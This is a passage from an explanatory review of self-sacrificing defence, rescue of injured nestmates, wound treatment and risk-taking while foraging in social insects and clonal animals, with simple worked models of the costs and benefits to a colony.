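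Parasitic flatworms also have soldiers. A single flatworm larva can enter a snail and found a clone that fills much of the snail's body, and rival flatworms may later invade the same snail. In 2011, Ryan Hechinger and colleagues described one species in which small, active worms with relatively large mouthparts attacked invaders, while much larger worms reproduced. Those soldiers might still have been able to grow into reproducing worms. In 2024, Daniel Metz and Hechinger reported that the soldiers of *Haplorchis pumilio*, a species that infects humans, clearly could not, because they had no reproductive tissue. Their muscular throats were about five times as large as those of reproducing worms.

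Anemone warriors and flatworm soldiers show that clones can evolve specialised defenders without the family structure of an ant colony. But they are weaker evidence than the aphids about dying for relatives, because they give up reproduction, which is a different sacrifice from dying in an attack.

### Defence depends on kinship

If defenders fight because it helps their genes to spread, they should defend unrelated animals less. The aphid *Pemphigus obesinymphae* provides a good test, because aphids from one clone sometimes move into another clone's gall. In 2001, Patrick Abbot and colleagues used genetic markers to tell the intruders from the residents. The intruders did not defend the foreign colony the way aphids defended their own. They also developed towards reproduction more quickly.

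An intruder therefore benefits from the gall's protection while leaving the defence to others. The intruders' faster development suggests that they respond to being among strangers, although the aphids that move might already have been less inclined to fight.

In 2004, David Giron and colleagues tested which competitors *Copidosoma* soldiers attack. The soldiers were more aggressive towards larvae that were less closely related to them, and competition for food in the host had no detectable effect. These results support the role of kinship, but they show whom soldiers will harm, so the aphid study is more direct evidence about whom a defender will protect.

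Metz and Hechinger found that *Haplorchis* soldiers attacked other species of flatworm but not unrelated members of their own species. The soldiers may be unable to tell their own clone from others, or fighting an equally well-armed clone may do more harm than good.

### Older defenders have less to lose

A colony loses less when an old worker dies than when a young one does, so old workers should be readier to die in its defence. If a worker saves the colony 5 units by bursting, the colony gains overall if it loses 2 units from that worker's death, but not if it loses 10.

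*Neocapritermes* termites fit this prediction. Šobotník, Bourguignon and colleagues (2012) found that workers became more prone to explode and less able to collect food as they aged. Their jaws wear down as their blue crystals grow, according to National Geographic's *Aging termites put on suicide backpacks full of chemical weapons*. In encounters with other termites, workers with blue crystals were more aggressive than younger workers and burst much sooner.

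The old workers also have a better weapon. Bourguignon and colleagues found no hydroquinones in the salivary glands of young workers and only traces of benzoquinones in the fluid they released. Bursting is therefore more effective in an old worker, and the colony also loses less when that worker dies, so the comparison between ages cannot separate the two effects. The build-up of poison may itself be an adaptation to ageing, since a worker that will soon be too worn to gather food can still defend the colony by bursting.

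In a 1989 study cited by Shorter and Rueppell, honeybee workers more than ten days old also stung more readily than younger ones, and workers carrying little nectar stung more readily than those carrying more. The nectar result suggests that a bee's value to the colony can change within a day, although a bee with a full stomach may be less inclined to sting for other reasons. The *Quadrartus* aphids that glue themselves to predators fit the same pattern, because they have finished reproducing.

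In *Nipponaphis* aphids, nymphs die defending the gall, although a nymph normally has more of its life ahead of it than an adult. When researchers tapped the aphids with a fine instrument, almost all of the youngest nymphs discharged their plastering secretion, but the adults did not. Nymphs are the colony's only gall defenders, and every nymph seems to develop the large cells associated with the secretion. Age therefore predicts who will die only when individuals of different ages can defend the colony.

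### Larger groups sting less per bee

Experiments have found that a honeybee stings less readily when she has more nestmates. The argument about expendable units seems to predict the opposite, because each bee is a smaller share of a larger colony. *Extracting individual characteristics from population data reveals a negative social effect* (Petrov, Hajnal and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which groups of 1 to 15 bees were put in a small arena with a rotating, leather-covered dummy, and the stings left in the leather were counted. In 92 trials with ten bees, an average of about 2.5 bees stung, and in 22 trials none did.

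A bee's sting releases alarm scent that encourages others to join in, so counts alone cannot show how group size affects each bee. Petrov and colleagues separated the effects with a model in which

$$r_k = r_0 + k\Delta$$

Here $r_k$ is the probability that a bee stings after $k$ others have done so, $r_0$ is the probability before anyone has stung, and $\Delta$ is the increase caused by each sting. If $r_0$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.2, there is a 64% chance neither of two bees will sting, a 24% chance one will, and a 12% chance both will. If the scent had no effect, the chance that both would sting would be 4%.

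When the researchers fitted the model to groups of different sizes, each sting recruited other bees less effectively in larger groups. The estimate of $\Delta$ fell with group size in all three sets of experiments, but significantly so only in the set that tested the most group sizes. In that set, bees in larger groups were also less likely to start an attack, but not clearly so in the other two.

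*Consistency and individuality of honeybee stinging behaviour across time and social contexts* (Kannan, Galizia and Nouvian, 2025) compared single bees with pairs, using about 150 of each with the main ingredient of the alarm scent and about 150 of each without it. Each bee or pair was tested four times. Without the added scent, single bees tried to sting in 40% of trials. If bees in pairs had been equally aggressive, at least one would have tried to sting in 64% of trials. But a pair was only about as likely to attack as a single bee, so each bee in a pair was less likely to attack than a bee alone. Kannan and colleagues report that this was the third time they had found the effect.

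The researchers left the leather off the dummy so that the bees would keep their stings and survive to be tested again. Of the single bees that stung in the first two trials, 75% stung again in the last two, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Some bees are evidently more likely to sting than others in the same circumstances.

The effect of group size makes sense if it depends on the benefit of one more sting. Suppose a bear leaves after 20 stings. If 20 bees are near the entrance, all of them must sting, and the colony may lose its honey if one holds back. If 200 bees are there, only 20 need to sting, and any others that did would die needlessly. A larger colony may lose less from one death, but it also gains less from one more defender when many others are ready to attack.

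Petrov and colleagues likewise suggest that the presence of nestmates keeps bees from attacking in excessive numbers after a slight disturbance. Shorter and Rueppell note that a colony that loses most of its workers in a battle is more vulnerable to the next attack.

These experiments used at most 15 bees, far fewer than a hive contains. Still, Kannan and colleagues cite a 1982 field test in which larger colonies left fewer stings in a target. They also cite studies of wasps and stingless bees in which aggression per insect fell as the group grew.

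### Why fatal defence is uncommon

Shorter and Rueppell's list of self-destructive defences has only 15 entries, some of which cover a whole genus or group of species. Four entries are for ants, although biologists have described well over 10,000 ant species. The list is incomplete, since it omits *Neocapritermes*, and Shorter and Rueppell expect researchers to find more cases.

How common suicidal defence is depends on how it is defined. Many termite soldiers keep their jaws locked in an opponent's wound, which Bourguignon and colleagues describe as a common form of suicidal defence. Some stingless bees die rather than let go of an insect they have bitten. Organs specialised for bursting and stings that tear off are much rarer.

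*Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* (Sun, Haynes and Zhou, 2018) lists self-destructive defence among the causes of death found only in eusocial insects. A solitary insect that died this way would usually have no relatives nearby to benefit. Sterility alone cannot explain this defence, however, because most eusocial insects have sterile or nearly sterile workers without self-destructive weapons.

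Colony size may be part of the answer. *Forelius* and honeybee colonies contain tens of thousands of workers or more, and each colony can lose a few with little harm. Bumblebees live in much smaller colonies and can sting repeatedly. In *Colony defence in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)*, Sarlak, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) jolted colonies of 20 workers and a queen. The bees searched for the source, buzzed, and sometimes raised their legs and pointed their stings at the threat. Such a warning can deter an enemy without the colony losing a worker. However, bumblebees differ from honeybees in many other ways, and *Temnothorax* ants leave the nest to die even though their colonies usually have no more than a few hundred workers.

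Suicidal defence also depends on the enemy and the insect's existing anatomy. A sting that stays in the skin works against a mammal, while glue works against ants because it can clog their legs and jaws. *Colobopsis* ants had glands that produced antiseptic compounds before some species began to burst. In *Neocapritermes*, the enzyme in the crystals belongs to a family that hardens the outer covering of many insects, and the glands that make it lie just beneath that covering. A species without a suitable gland or sting would need many more evolutionary changes before a worker's death could do an enemy much harm.

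## Rescue and treatment of injured ants

*Megaponera analis*, an African ant that eats only termites, carries injured workers home after a fight and treats their wounds. This behaviour is the strongest evidence that a worker can be worth saving even if she will never reproduce. However, a colony that can easily replace its workers should not put much effort into saving injured ones.

### Carrying injured raiders home

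A scout leads 200 to 500 ants to termites feeding up to 50 metres from the nest. Large workers break open the soil covering the termites, and smaller ones rush in to kill them and drag them out. Termite soldiers fight back with their big jaws, biting off legs and antennae or clamping on to an ant and not letting go.

Frank, Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *Saving the injured*, observed 420 raids in Ivory Coast. After a typical raid, ants carried three nestmates home. A colony rescued 9 to 15 ants a day and produced about 13 new workers a day, so rescues made up a large part of its turnover.

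To test whether rescue helps, the researchers took 60 ants that nestmates were carrying and made them walk home alone. Of these, 32% died, compared with 10% of 20 healthy ants. Spiders caused most of the deaths. Ants with a termite still attached moved at less than 5% of normal speed, and half of them died. Of 40 injured ants that nestmates carried home, 38 joined later raids, some within an hour. An ant that loses two legs stumbles at first, but after a day in the nest it runs about as fast as a healthy one.

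An injured ant calls for help with two sulphur compounds from glands beside its jaws. When researchers put the contents of these glands on healthy ants, nestmates carried those ants home too. Ants attacked injured members of other colonies. They ignored injured nestmates on the way out to a raid, when a rescuer would have had to walk home without the column's protection.

### How much larger rescue makes a colony

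Frank and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to estimate what a colony gains from rescue. Let $e$ be the share of healthy workers injured each day, $f$ the share of those that survive, $m$ the ordinary daily death rate and $\mu$ the extra death rate of ants with an old injury. When births balance deaths, the colony has

$$1 + \frac{fe}{\mu + m}$$

times as many workers as a colony that loses every injured ant.

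For lost limbs, the researchers estimated $e$ at 0.17% a day and $m$ at 0.76%. They set $\mu$ equal to $e$, assuming that a second injury always kills. The colony is about 18% larger if every injured ant survives than if none do. But 68% of injured ants would get home without help, and their survival alone makes the colony about 12% larger. The researchers put the difference due to rescue at 6.0%. Only 21% of the carried ants had lost a limb, and extending the estimate to all carried ants gives the study's main figure, a colony 28.7% larger.

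That figure is probably too high. The model predicted that about 21% of ants would have an old injury, and the researchers checked this against ants setting out on raids, 21% of which had lost a leg or antenna. *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant* (Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair, 2018) later reported that only about 5% of 7,240 ants from six whole colonies had such injuries. If the model uses 5% instead, the gain from rescuing ants with lost limbs falls to about 1.7%, and extending the calculation to all carried ants gives a gain of about 8%.

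The model also assumes that an old injury does not otherwise shorten an ant's life. Turza and Miler found that it does in another species, *Formica cinerea* (*Injury shortens life expectancy in ants and affects some risk-related decisions*, 2023). If old injuries doubled the ordinary death rate in *Megaponera*, the original 6.0% would fall to about 3.6%.

Even a gain of 1.7% could be enough for rescue to evolve, because rescue takes so little effort. The large workers that carry injured ants are walking home anyway, and only about 30% of the ants in a returning column carry prey.

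### When rescue is worthwhile

In terms of the replacement cost $L$ from the earlier formula, rescue is worthwhile when

$$sL > h$$

where $s$ is how much rescue raises the injured ant's chance of survival and $h$ is what the colony spends on the rescue, including any risk to the rescuer. If $L$ is 10 units and rescue raises survival from 68% to 100%, it is worth 3.2 units. A rescuer with the same replacement cost should then accept up to a 32% chance of dying, if the rescue has no other costs.

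Rescue benefits a colony less when workers die quickly from other causes, because a rescued ant may soon die anyway. A *Megaponera* colony has about 1,400 workers and replaces roughly 1% of them a day. If ordinary deaths were ten times as common, the model's 6% gain would fall to about 0.7%. Frank and colleagues therefore expected army ants, which have a very high turnover, to benefit less from rescue, but had not tested this.

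In the model, colony size alone does not affect the benefit of rescue. A colony of 100,000 workers would gain the same percentage from rescue as one of 1,000 if its workers were injured and died at the same rates. Large colonies benefit less from rescuing workers only if those workers have short lives or are easy to replace.

The injury must also be one that an ant can survive. If half of all injured ants died whatever their nestmates did, the gain from rescue would halve. Termite soldiers usually bite off a limb or cling to one, and the researchers saw only six fatal injuries at the hunting ground in 53 raids. Ants that gather seeds or nectar have fewer survivable injuries. Ants that use a busy permanent trail also have less need to carry the wounded, since passing nestmates keep predators away.

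*Life expectancy in ants explains variation in helpfulness regardless of phylogenetic relatedness* compared species and found that ants from longer-lived species were more likely to rescue nestmates, which supports the point about turnover. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants*, published in 2026, reports that 25 ant species are known to rescue, a tiny share of all ant species.

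Workers from the same colony also differ in whether they help others. Researchers restrained a *Cataglyphis niger* worker on sand and released other workers one at a time to see which would help. *Why not every ant helps* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2026) reports that the helpers differed from the others in gene activity in the nervous system, but not in body size or energy reserves. A model based on the average worker's value does not explain this variation.

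### Ants too badly injured to save

*Megaponera* workers rarely rescue an ant that is likely to die. In the 2018 study, Frank and colleagues cut two legs off some ants and five legs off others, then placed them in front of nestmates returning from a raid. The nestmates carried home 45% of the ants that had lost two legs but only 5% of those that had lost five. They spent longer investigating the badly injured ants before moving on.

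The difference seems to come from the injured ant's behaviour rather than from any judgement by the rescuer. A lightly injured ant tucks in its legs like a pupa when a nestmate touches it, which makes it easy to carry. An ant that has lost five legs keeps flailing and turning as it tries to stand. When the researchers coated such ants with the help signal, nestmates tried to pick them up more often but still had trouble carrying them. Workers soon carried the badly injured ants back out of the nest, and the researchers found them dead within a day.

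Frank and colleagues suggest that an injured ant first tries to regain a resting position and calls for help only once it has done so. An ant that cannot stand never calls, which may be why it appears to refuse help. The colony thus avoids wasting effort on it without any ant having to assess the injury.

*Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help* reports a similar pattern in *Formica cinerea* workers poisoned with carbon dioxide. When an antlion, an insect larva that digs pit traps, caught one of these dying ants, nestmates rescued it less often, started later and gave up sooner. These ants still had all their legs, so difficulty standing is a less likely explanation, but the poisoning may have weakened their ability to call.

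### Treating infected wounds

Rescued ants still have open wounds, which nestmates lick for up to four minutes at a time while holding the injured limb in place with their jaws and front legs. To test whether this helps, Frank and colleagues cut two legs off ants and kept them alone on soil from near the nest. Within 24 hours, 80% had died, compared with 10% of ants that had first spent an hour with their nestmates. On sterilised soil, 20% of untreated ants died, which suggests that infection caused most of the deaths on the nest soil.

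Treatment also works once bacteria are in the wound. In *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*, Frank, Kesner and colleagues (2023) infected ants' wounds with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common soil bacterium. Within 36 hours, 93% of the ants kept alone died, compared with 8% of those returned to their nestmates.

Part of the treatment comes from the metapleural gland, at the back of the thorax. A worker first licks the wound clean, then collects secretion from her own gland or the patient's and applies it with her mouth. The researchers found 112 organic compounds and 41 proteins in the secretion, many of which probably fight microbes. They plugged the gland openings of every worker in some groups, and all 12 infected ants in those groups died, compared with four of 12 in groups with open glands. The groups were small. Plugging made no difference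 to ants with clean wounds, so the plugs probably did little harm.

Ten to 12 hours after the injury, workers applied the secretion more often to infected wounds than to clean ones. By then, the waxes on infected ants differed from those on ants with clean wounds, which may be how nestmates tell them apart.

In *Cataglyphis nodus*, workers give less care to a nestmate once her leg wound is infected, and often expel her from the nest. Expelling her makes sense if treatment would probably fail and she might infect others.

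### Amputation

The Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, has no metapleural gland, and its workers sometimes bite off an injured leg instead. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024) cut ants on either the femur (upper leg) or the tibia (lower leg), infected the wounds, and returned the ants to their nestmates.

Workers amputated the injured legs of 21 of the 24 ants with femur wounds by biting through them near the body. All 21 survived, and the other three died. Three ants are too few to show much about whether amputation helps, and nestmates might have left them alone because they were already dying. Better evidence comes from isolated ants whose infected legs the researchers amputated an hour after infection. These ants survived about as well as those whose nestmates did the amputation, and much better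 than isolated ants that kept the infected leg.

Workers cleaned tibia wounds and never amputated for them. They spent about 36 minutes cleaning a tibia wound over the first six hours, twice as long as they spent on femur wounds. Smithsonian magazine's *Carpenter Ants Perform Life-Saving Amputations to Treat Leg Injuries* reports that survival from tibia wounds was about 75% with nestmates and 15% in isolation.

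The ants use the treatment that works for each type of wound. Amputating legs with infected tibia wounds helped only when researchers did it immediately, but ants always took at least 40 minutes to amputate. Most of the muscle that moves blood through the leg is in the femur, so a wound there probably slows circulation and gives nestmates time to remove the leg before bacteria reach the body.

Unlike *Megaponera*, these ants amputated clean and infected legs at similar rates. University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025) reports that workers of a related African species, *Camponotus maculatus*, also amputate regardless of a wound's age or whether it is infected, and that amputation more than doubles survival. Once an infection is apparent, it is too late for amputation to stop it. If an ant can work nearly as well on five legs as on six, the colony loses little from an unnecessary amputation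 and much more from a missed one.

A later University of Würzburg release, *Ants: Who looks after the injured in a colony?*, says that the carpenter ants that perform amputations are mainly workers switching from indoor to outdoor duties. *Feeding ecology and behavioral adaptations shape injury patterns in central European ants* (2026) describes possible amputation in two more species, *Lasius alienus* and *Temnothorax parvulus*.

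### Pain as a way of getting help

An animal that nestmates can save may benefit from making its injury obvious. Finlay and Syal (2014) propose in *The pain of altruism* that a similar benefit shaped human pain. They suggest that humans feel pain and show distress in many situations that are not painful for closely related primates, because ancestors who were motivated to ask for help survived more often than thick-skinned or stoic ones.

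If this applies to other animals, social life could strengthen signs of distress, and perhaps pain itself, which is the opposite of what the argument about expendable units implies. A *Megaponera* worker that calls for help may get home safely and have her wound treated, whereas a solitary wasp with a damaged leg has nobody to call and might attract a predator by showing distress.

Dawson and colleagues note that sick animals in groups often hide their illness because others may attack or exclude them. Relatives have less reason to attack or exclude a sick animal, since they benefit genetically when it recovers. Animals should therefore be able to show injuries more openly among close kin.

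The ants fit this part of the theory well, because their signals bring help that saves lives. In the 2018 study, ants that had lost two legs moved slowly and kept falling over beside a column of nestmates, but ran at about the column's speed when alone. Frank and colleagues suggest that moving slowly makes an injured ant easier to find, while running home reduces its risk from predators when no help is available. They do not consider this cheating, because the ants really are injured and the colony benefits from saving them.

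But the signals are a poor guide to how much pain an ant feels, if it feels any. Ants that have lost two legs call for help, but those that have lost five seem not to. The signal depends on whether help would be useful as well as on how bad the injury is. An ant might also release it by reflex, without feeling anything. The signals also differ between species. *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?* cites experiments showing that secretions from the same glands do not prompt rescue in *Formica cinerea*.

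An ant's calm during treatment is equally ambiguous. Frank told National Geographic that an ant having its leg amputated does not seem to complain. The ant may feel little, or natural selection could have favoured keeping still even if the bites hurt, because struggling would delay an operation that could save its life.

Finlay and Syal's theory requires that pain make an animal more likely to seek help, and that animals that feel more pain survive better as a result. A signal alone does not show this, and none of the rescue experiments measured it. One test would be to compare lasting sensitization, of the kind that Vorjans and colleagues studied in *Lasius niger*, in *Megaponera* and a related ant that hunts alone, *Paltothyreus tarsatus*. Stronger sensitization in *Megaponera* would support the theory, and weaker sensitization would better fit the argument about expendable workers. The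 comparison would be imperfect because *Paltothyreus* has the same chemical signal and responds to it by digging, probably to free trapped nestmates.

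## Whether workers take more risks when foraging

If colonies benefit from carrying injured workers home, they should also benefit from keeping healthy ones out of danger. In mathematical models, including the one by Clark and Dukas, a worker bee should avoid predators, but less strongly than a solitary bee. Dukas (2001), in *Effects of perceived danger on flower choice by bees*, uses these models to answer an earlier argument by some biologists that a worker could ignore predators without affecting the colony's reproduction, because workers rarely reproduce.

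### Honeybees and predators

Experiments show that honeybee workers respond to danger when foraging. Dukas trained bees to drink from artificial flowers, then gave each bee a choice between two flowers with the same syrup. When one flower held a freshly killed bee, 19 of 20 bees chose the other. When one held a dead spider, 6 of 24 bees landed on it, compared with 13 of 24 when the flower held a white plastic cylinder of similar size instead. The bees were therefore avoiding something about the spider and not just an unfamiliar object.

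Dukas also struck at feeding bees with a rubber spider on a wire. Only one in ten came back within ten minutes, compared with nine in ten undisturbed bees. The attacked bees were uninjured, and nearly all turned up within an hour at another feeder with weaker syrup, giving up better food to avoid the place where the spider struck.

Honeybees also adjust to the size of the threat. Bray and Nieh (2014), in *Non-Consumptive Predator Effects Shape Honey Bee Foraging and Recruitment Dancing*, tied live praying mantises beside one of two identical feeders. Bees did not avoid small, young mantises, which never managed to kill a bee, but about two-thirds avoided an adult that had not killed one. Once an adult had caught a bee, only 8% of later visitors chose its feeder. In another test, with very rich food, a poor season and no second feeder, about 70% of the trained bees kept coming after an adult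 mantis appeared.

None of this shows whether honeybees are bolder or more timid than solitary bees. Dukas adds that beekeepers have favoured gentle honeybees, and that gentleness in the hive may go with less wariness at flowers. If so, wild bees would be more cautious than managed honeybees.

### How careful a bee should be

A bee can hover in front of a flower and look for predators before landing, but the time it spends looking is time it could have spent collecting food. For a solitary female, the best compromise is the one that gives her the most offspring. Let $S$ be her chance of surviving long enough to gather food for one egg, and $M$ the number of eggs she has time to provide for if nothing kills her. She completes the first egg with probability $S$, the second with probability $S^2$, and so on, so her expected number of eggs is

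$$W = S + S^2 + \dots + S^M = \frac{S\,(1-S^M)}{1-S}$$

Suppose a bee that lands without looking has time to lay ten eggs, with a 10% risk of dying before she lays each one. She can expect to lay 5.9 eggs. If looking before she lands halves the risk but leaves time for only eight eggs, she can expect to lay 6.4, so she should look. If looking leaves time for only seven, she can expect to lay 5.7, so she should land without looking.

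A colony can replace a worker that dies, so the best strategy for a worker can differ from that of a solitary bee. Imagine a colony that keeps one forager at work all season, rearing a successor whenever she dies. With the same risks as before, hasty foragers bring home ten loads over the season and one of them dies on average, while careful foragers bring home eight loads and 0.4 of them die. If rearing a successor uses up the equivalent of $L$ loads, hasty foragers bring in a net $10 - L$ loads and careful ones $8 - 0.4L$. Haste is better when $L$ is below about 3.3. Above that, workers do better to look before they land, as the solitary bee does.

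A more detailed model for solitary bees treats looking as gathering evidence about whether a flower hides a predator. A bee should look for longer when predators are more common or better hidden. In a worked example where rich flowers held twice as much food as poor ones, a bee following the best strategy wrongly rejected safe poor flowers almost three times as often as safe rich ones. Two species could therefore differ in how often they avoid danger simply because they visit different flowers.

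At least one species of solitary bee, *Nomia strigata*, behaves broadly as the model predicts. In Singapore, experimenters glued dead ants to flowers the bees visited. The bees spent longer examining flowers with a weaver ant, which preys on them, and rejected nine of these 50 flowers. They rejected one of 50 flowers with a harmless species of ant and none of the 50 without ants.

### Comparing social and solitary species

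Romero, Antiqueira and Koricheva (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Predation Risk Effects on Pollinator Behaviour*, combined studies that counted insects' visits to flowers with and without predators. They expressed each result as a log response ratio:

$$\ln R = \ln\left(\frac{\text{visits with predators}}{\text{visits without predators}}\right)$$

A value of zero means predators made no difference. If a flower gets ten visits an hour without a spider and five with a spider, the ratio is a half and its natural logarithm is −0.69. On this scale, halving and doubling are equally large changes in opposite directions.

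When a live predator was present, social bees and wasps made 35% fewer visits on average (−0.43), and solitary ones made 55% fewer (−0.79). The difference is in the direction expected from the argument about expendable units, but it was not statistically significant. If social and solitary species responded alike, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

The samples were small, with 11 estimates for social species and eight for solitary ones. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 17% to 57% fewer visits for the social species and from 31% to 81% fewer for the solitary ones. These results are consistent with workers being much bolder than solitary insects or somewhat more cautious, so they are weak evidence both for greater boldness in workers and for equal caution in the two groups.

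The pattern was reversed for time spent on flowers, which predators reduced by 68% in social species and 43% in solitary ones, though the difference was again not significant. When Romero and colleagues left out the wasps, the reductions were almost equal, at 58% for social bees and 56% for solitary bees, but these averages came from only six and four estimates. Leaving out the wasps also narrowed the difference in visits but did not eliminate it.

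Visits also depend on whether an insect notices the predator. Live crab spiders, which can match the colour of petals, reduced pollinators' visits by 25%, while artificial spiders reduced them by 78%. A bee that lands beside a spider may be bold or may not have seen it.

Some direct comparisons contradict the prediction. For *The effects of predation risk from crab spiders on bee foraging behavior* (2006), Reader, Higginson and colleagues watched honeybees and a solitary bee species on flowers in central Portugal. The honeybees were less likely to inspect or accept a flower with a crab spider on it, but the solitary bees did not avoid the spiders.

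*Social but not solitary bees reject dangerous flowers* (Llandres Lopez, Gonzálves and Rodríguez-Gironés, 2013) reports an even sharper contrast in an experiment with seven species. The researchers imitated a predator's attack by pinching a bee with forceps as it landed on a flower head, then compared visits to that flower head with visits to untouched ones. Three species of honeybee and one bumblebee strongly rejected the flower heads where a bee had been pinched, while three solitary species visited both kinds at similar rates.

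### Warnings from other bees

The pinching experiment is probably better evidence about communication than about fear. If the social bees had been reacting to body fluids or some other by-product of injury, solitary bees should have reacted too. Llandres Lopez and colleagues conclude that the social bees release an alarm scent that evolved because it warns others.

*Predation Cues in Solitary bee Nests* gives the evolutionary reason to expect this difference. A warning signal should evolve only if it benefits the signaller, directly or through its relatives. A honeybee may have nestmates foraging nearby, whereas a solitary bee may have no close relatives in the area.

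*Nomia strigata*, one of the three solitary species that ignored the pinching, also hesitated in front of weaver ants and sometimes refused to land, so it can avoid danger that it detects. Its failure to react to pinching is therefore poor evidence that it is less wary of predators than a honeybee is.

Warnings can also pass between species. *Bees eavesdrop upon informative and persistent signal compounds in alarm pheromones* reports that Asian honeybees respond to a compound in the alarm scent of giant honeybees, which share their flowers and some of their predators. A count of one species' visits to a patch of flowers may therefore depend on which other bees have recently been attacked there.

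Honeybees also share information through their dances. In Bray and Nieh's experiment, bees that kept visiting a feeder with a mantis performed 1.8 times fewer dance circuits afterwards even if the mantis had not attacked, and 2.7 times fewer if it had killed a bee.

When foragers dance less for a dangerous patch, fewer recruits come, and bees that never saw the predator can seem afraid of it. Suppose ten foragers would normally recruit 20 more. If the ten keep visiting the patch but recruit only 11, the number of bees there falls from 30 to 21. An observer would count 30% fewer bees, although none of the original foragers had stayed away.

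Romero and colleagues expected social species to avoid predators more because experienced workers can steer others away from dangerous flowers. They also recognised that social species might avoid predators less because losing one worker does little harm to the colony. If both effects exist, they may partly cancel out in counts of visits. A cleaner test would present inexperienced social and solitary bees, one at a time, with the same predator on the same flowers, with no scent or dance to warn them.

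### Vulnerable species

A predator can be more dangerous to some species than to others, regardless of how social they are. Dukas and Morse (2005), in *Crab spiders show mixed effects on flower-visiting bees*, compared ten milkweed patches that had crab spiders with ten paired patches that had none. Honeybees were scarcer in the patches with spiders, but two species of bumblebee were not. The spiders killed honeybees at three times the rate at which they killed bumblebees.

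Honeybees and bumblebees are both social, so sociality cannot explain the difference. Colony size would predict the reverse, since each honeybee is a much smaller part of her colony. The simplest explanation is that honeybees are in greater danger of being eaten.

Comparisons with solitary insects also depend on how vulnerable each species is to predators. In *Response of pollinators to the tradeoff between resource acquisition and predator avoidance*, Llandres, De Mas and Rodríguez-Gironés added crab spiders to some patches of corn marigold, removed them from others, and added sugar solution to half the patches of each kind. Honeybees avoided the patches with spiders. Hoverflies, which are solitary, were most common in the patches with spiders and no added sugar.

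The hoverflies were harder for spiders to catch than the honeybees were. Llandres and colleagues suggest that the hoverflies went where they faced less competition from honeybees. On this account, the hoverflies, which are solitary, used the more dangerous patch because the spiders there were less of a danger to them than to honeybees. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how much an individual of either species had to lose by dying.

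More food partly made up for the danger. Added sugar raised the number of visiting honeybees by 78% in patches with spiders and more than doubled it in safe patches.

### Differences among workers

Comparing workers of the same species removes many of these complications, because the workers have similar senses and warn one another in similar ways. But some workers' deaths may harm the colony more than others'.

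One such difference is body size. A large bumblebee worker takes more food to rear than a small one, so she should be more careful, all else being equal. *Intraspecific variation in body size of bumblebee workers influences anti-predator behaviour* fits that prediction. Small workers rarely changed their behaviour around artificial spiders, and did so only at flowers that had no nectar and held large model spiders. This is the opposite of the pattern between species, where larger pollinators respond less to predators. But large workers may also see predators better, so the result does not show whether the food needed to replace them makes them more careful.

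The colony's need for food also matters. Llandres and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which bumblebees were more likely to flee from a model predator when their nest held more food. A load of nectar is worth more to a hungry colony, so its workers should accept more danger to get it. The value of the food differs between the two cases, but the number of offspring a worker could have does not.

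Life expectancy provides the most direct test of whether workers face danger more readily when they have less to lose. Colonies lose less by sending old workers outside because those workers have little time left to live, so workers of any age with short life expectancies should also move to dangerous jobs sooner.

Michał Woyciechowski and Dawid Moroń found that honeybee workers with a shortened life expectancy began foraging earlier. This supports the prediction, but whatever shortens a bee's life may also speed up the bodily changes that normally turn a nest bee into a forager. Sick bees also sometimes leave the hive without foraging.

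A bee near the end of her life may also accept flowers that a younger one would refuse, for reasons unrelated to predators. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) note that honeybees take poorer flowers as their wings wear out. Flying with damaged wings takes more effort, so a bee may save effort by accepting the nearest flowers. If some of those flowers hide spiders, she will seem more willing to risk predation than she is.

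Harvester ants divide labour by age in the same way, with the oldest workers doing the foraging. In 1981, Sanford Porter and Clive Jorgensen asked whether foragers were "a disposable caste", meaning a group the colony could lose without much harm. Foragers' short lives in the wild fit the phrase, but Kwapich and Tschinkel's pen experiment showed that many die when they could still have done useful work. Their high death rate shows that foraging is dangerous, but not that an individual forager would choose a dangerous path over a safe one more often than a solitary insect would.

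### Trading food against danger

Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill (1990) studied how colonies of the ant *Lasius pallitarsis* weigh food against danger from predators. According to *Fearful Foragers* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2013), colonies preferred the better of two feeding places but sent fewer ants there as the danger increased, and grew more slowly as a result.

Nonacs and Dill measured food and danger in the same unit, workers. If a richer place lets a colony rear 12 more workers a week and predators there kill eight, the colony gains four. If predators kill 15, it loses three and should stay away. Bumblebees can make a comparable trade-off between sugar and heat that could burn them.

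Tan and colleagues ran a similar test with Asian honeybees and two kinds of hornet, one four times as heavy as the other. When all the feeders held equally sweet syrup, the bees visited the feeder without a hornet most often and the one with the larger hornet least often. They did not avoid a harmless butterfly, so size alone does not explain why they avoided the hornets.

The researchers then made the sweeter feeders more dangerous. The feeder with a 15% sugar solution had no hornet, the 30% feeder had the small one and the 45% feeder had the large one. Bees tested one at a time reduced their visits only to the 45% feeder. When whole colonies could send foragers, the number of foragers fell at both feeders with hornets, including by 55% at the 30% feeder.

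Colonies brought in an average of 2.7 times as many bees as the researchers had trained when hornets were absent, but only 1.3 times as many when hornets were present. The colonies were therefore more cautious than their members appeared to be. Tan and colleagues think individual bees kept visiting but danced less, which would match what Bray and Nieh later found.

Part of the difference between the colony and single-bee results may come from how the researchers measured foraging. They counted the bees at each feeder in the colony test, but recorded each single bee's choices as shares of her visits. A single bee that avoided the sweetest feeder therefore raised the other feeders' shares, whereas a colony could send fewer bees to every feeder. The single bees had also spent about two days learning to use all three feeders before the hornets appeared. Still, 36 of the 45 single bees completed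 all ten visits with hornets present, so most were willing to keep foraging.

A colony can thus limit its losses without making each worker timid. The few bees that already know a dangerous patch keep collecting from it, but fewer newcomers join them.

### Steady and variable food

Risk can also mean uncertainty about how much food a forager will find. In 2021, Massimo De Agrò and colleagues tested how individual workers of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, respond to this kind of risk. The ants learned that one scent led to a sugar solution of 0.55 moles per litre, and that another led with equal chance to 0.1 or 1.0, which also averages 0.55. In a Y-shaped maze, 91% of the ants chose the scent with the fixed reward.

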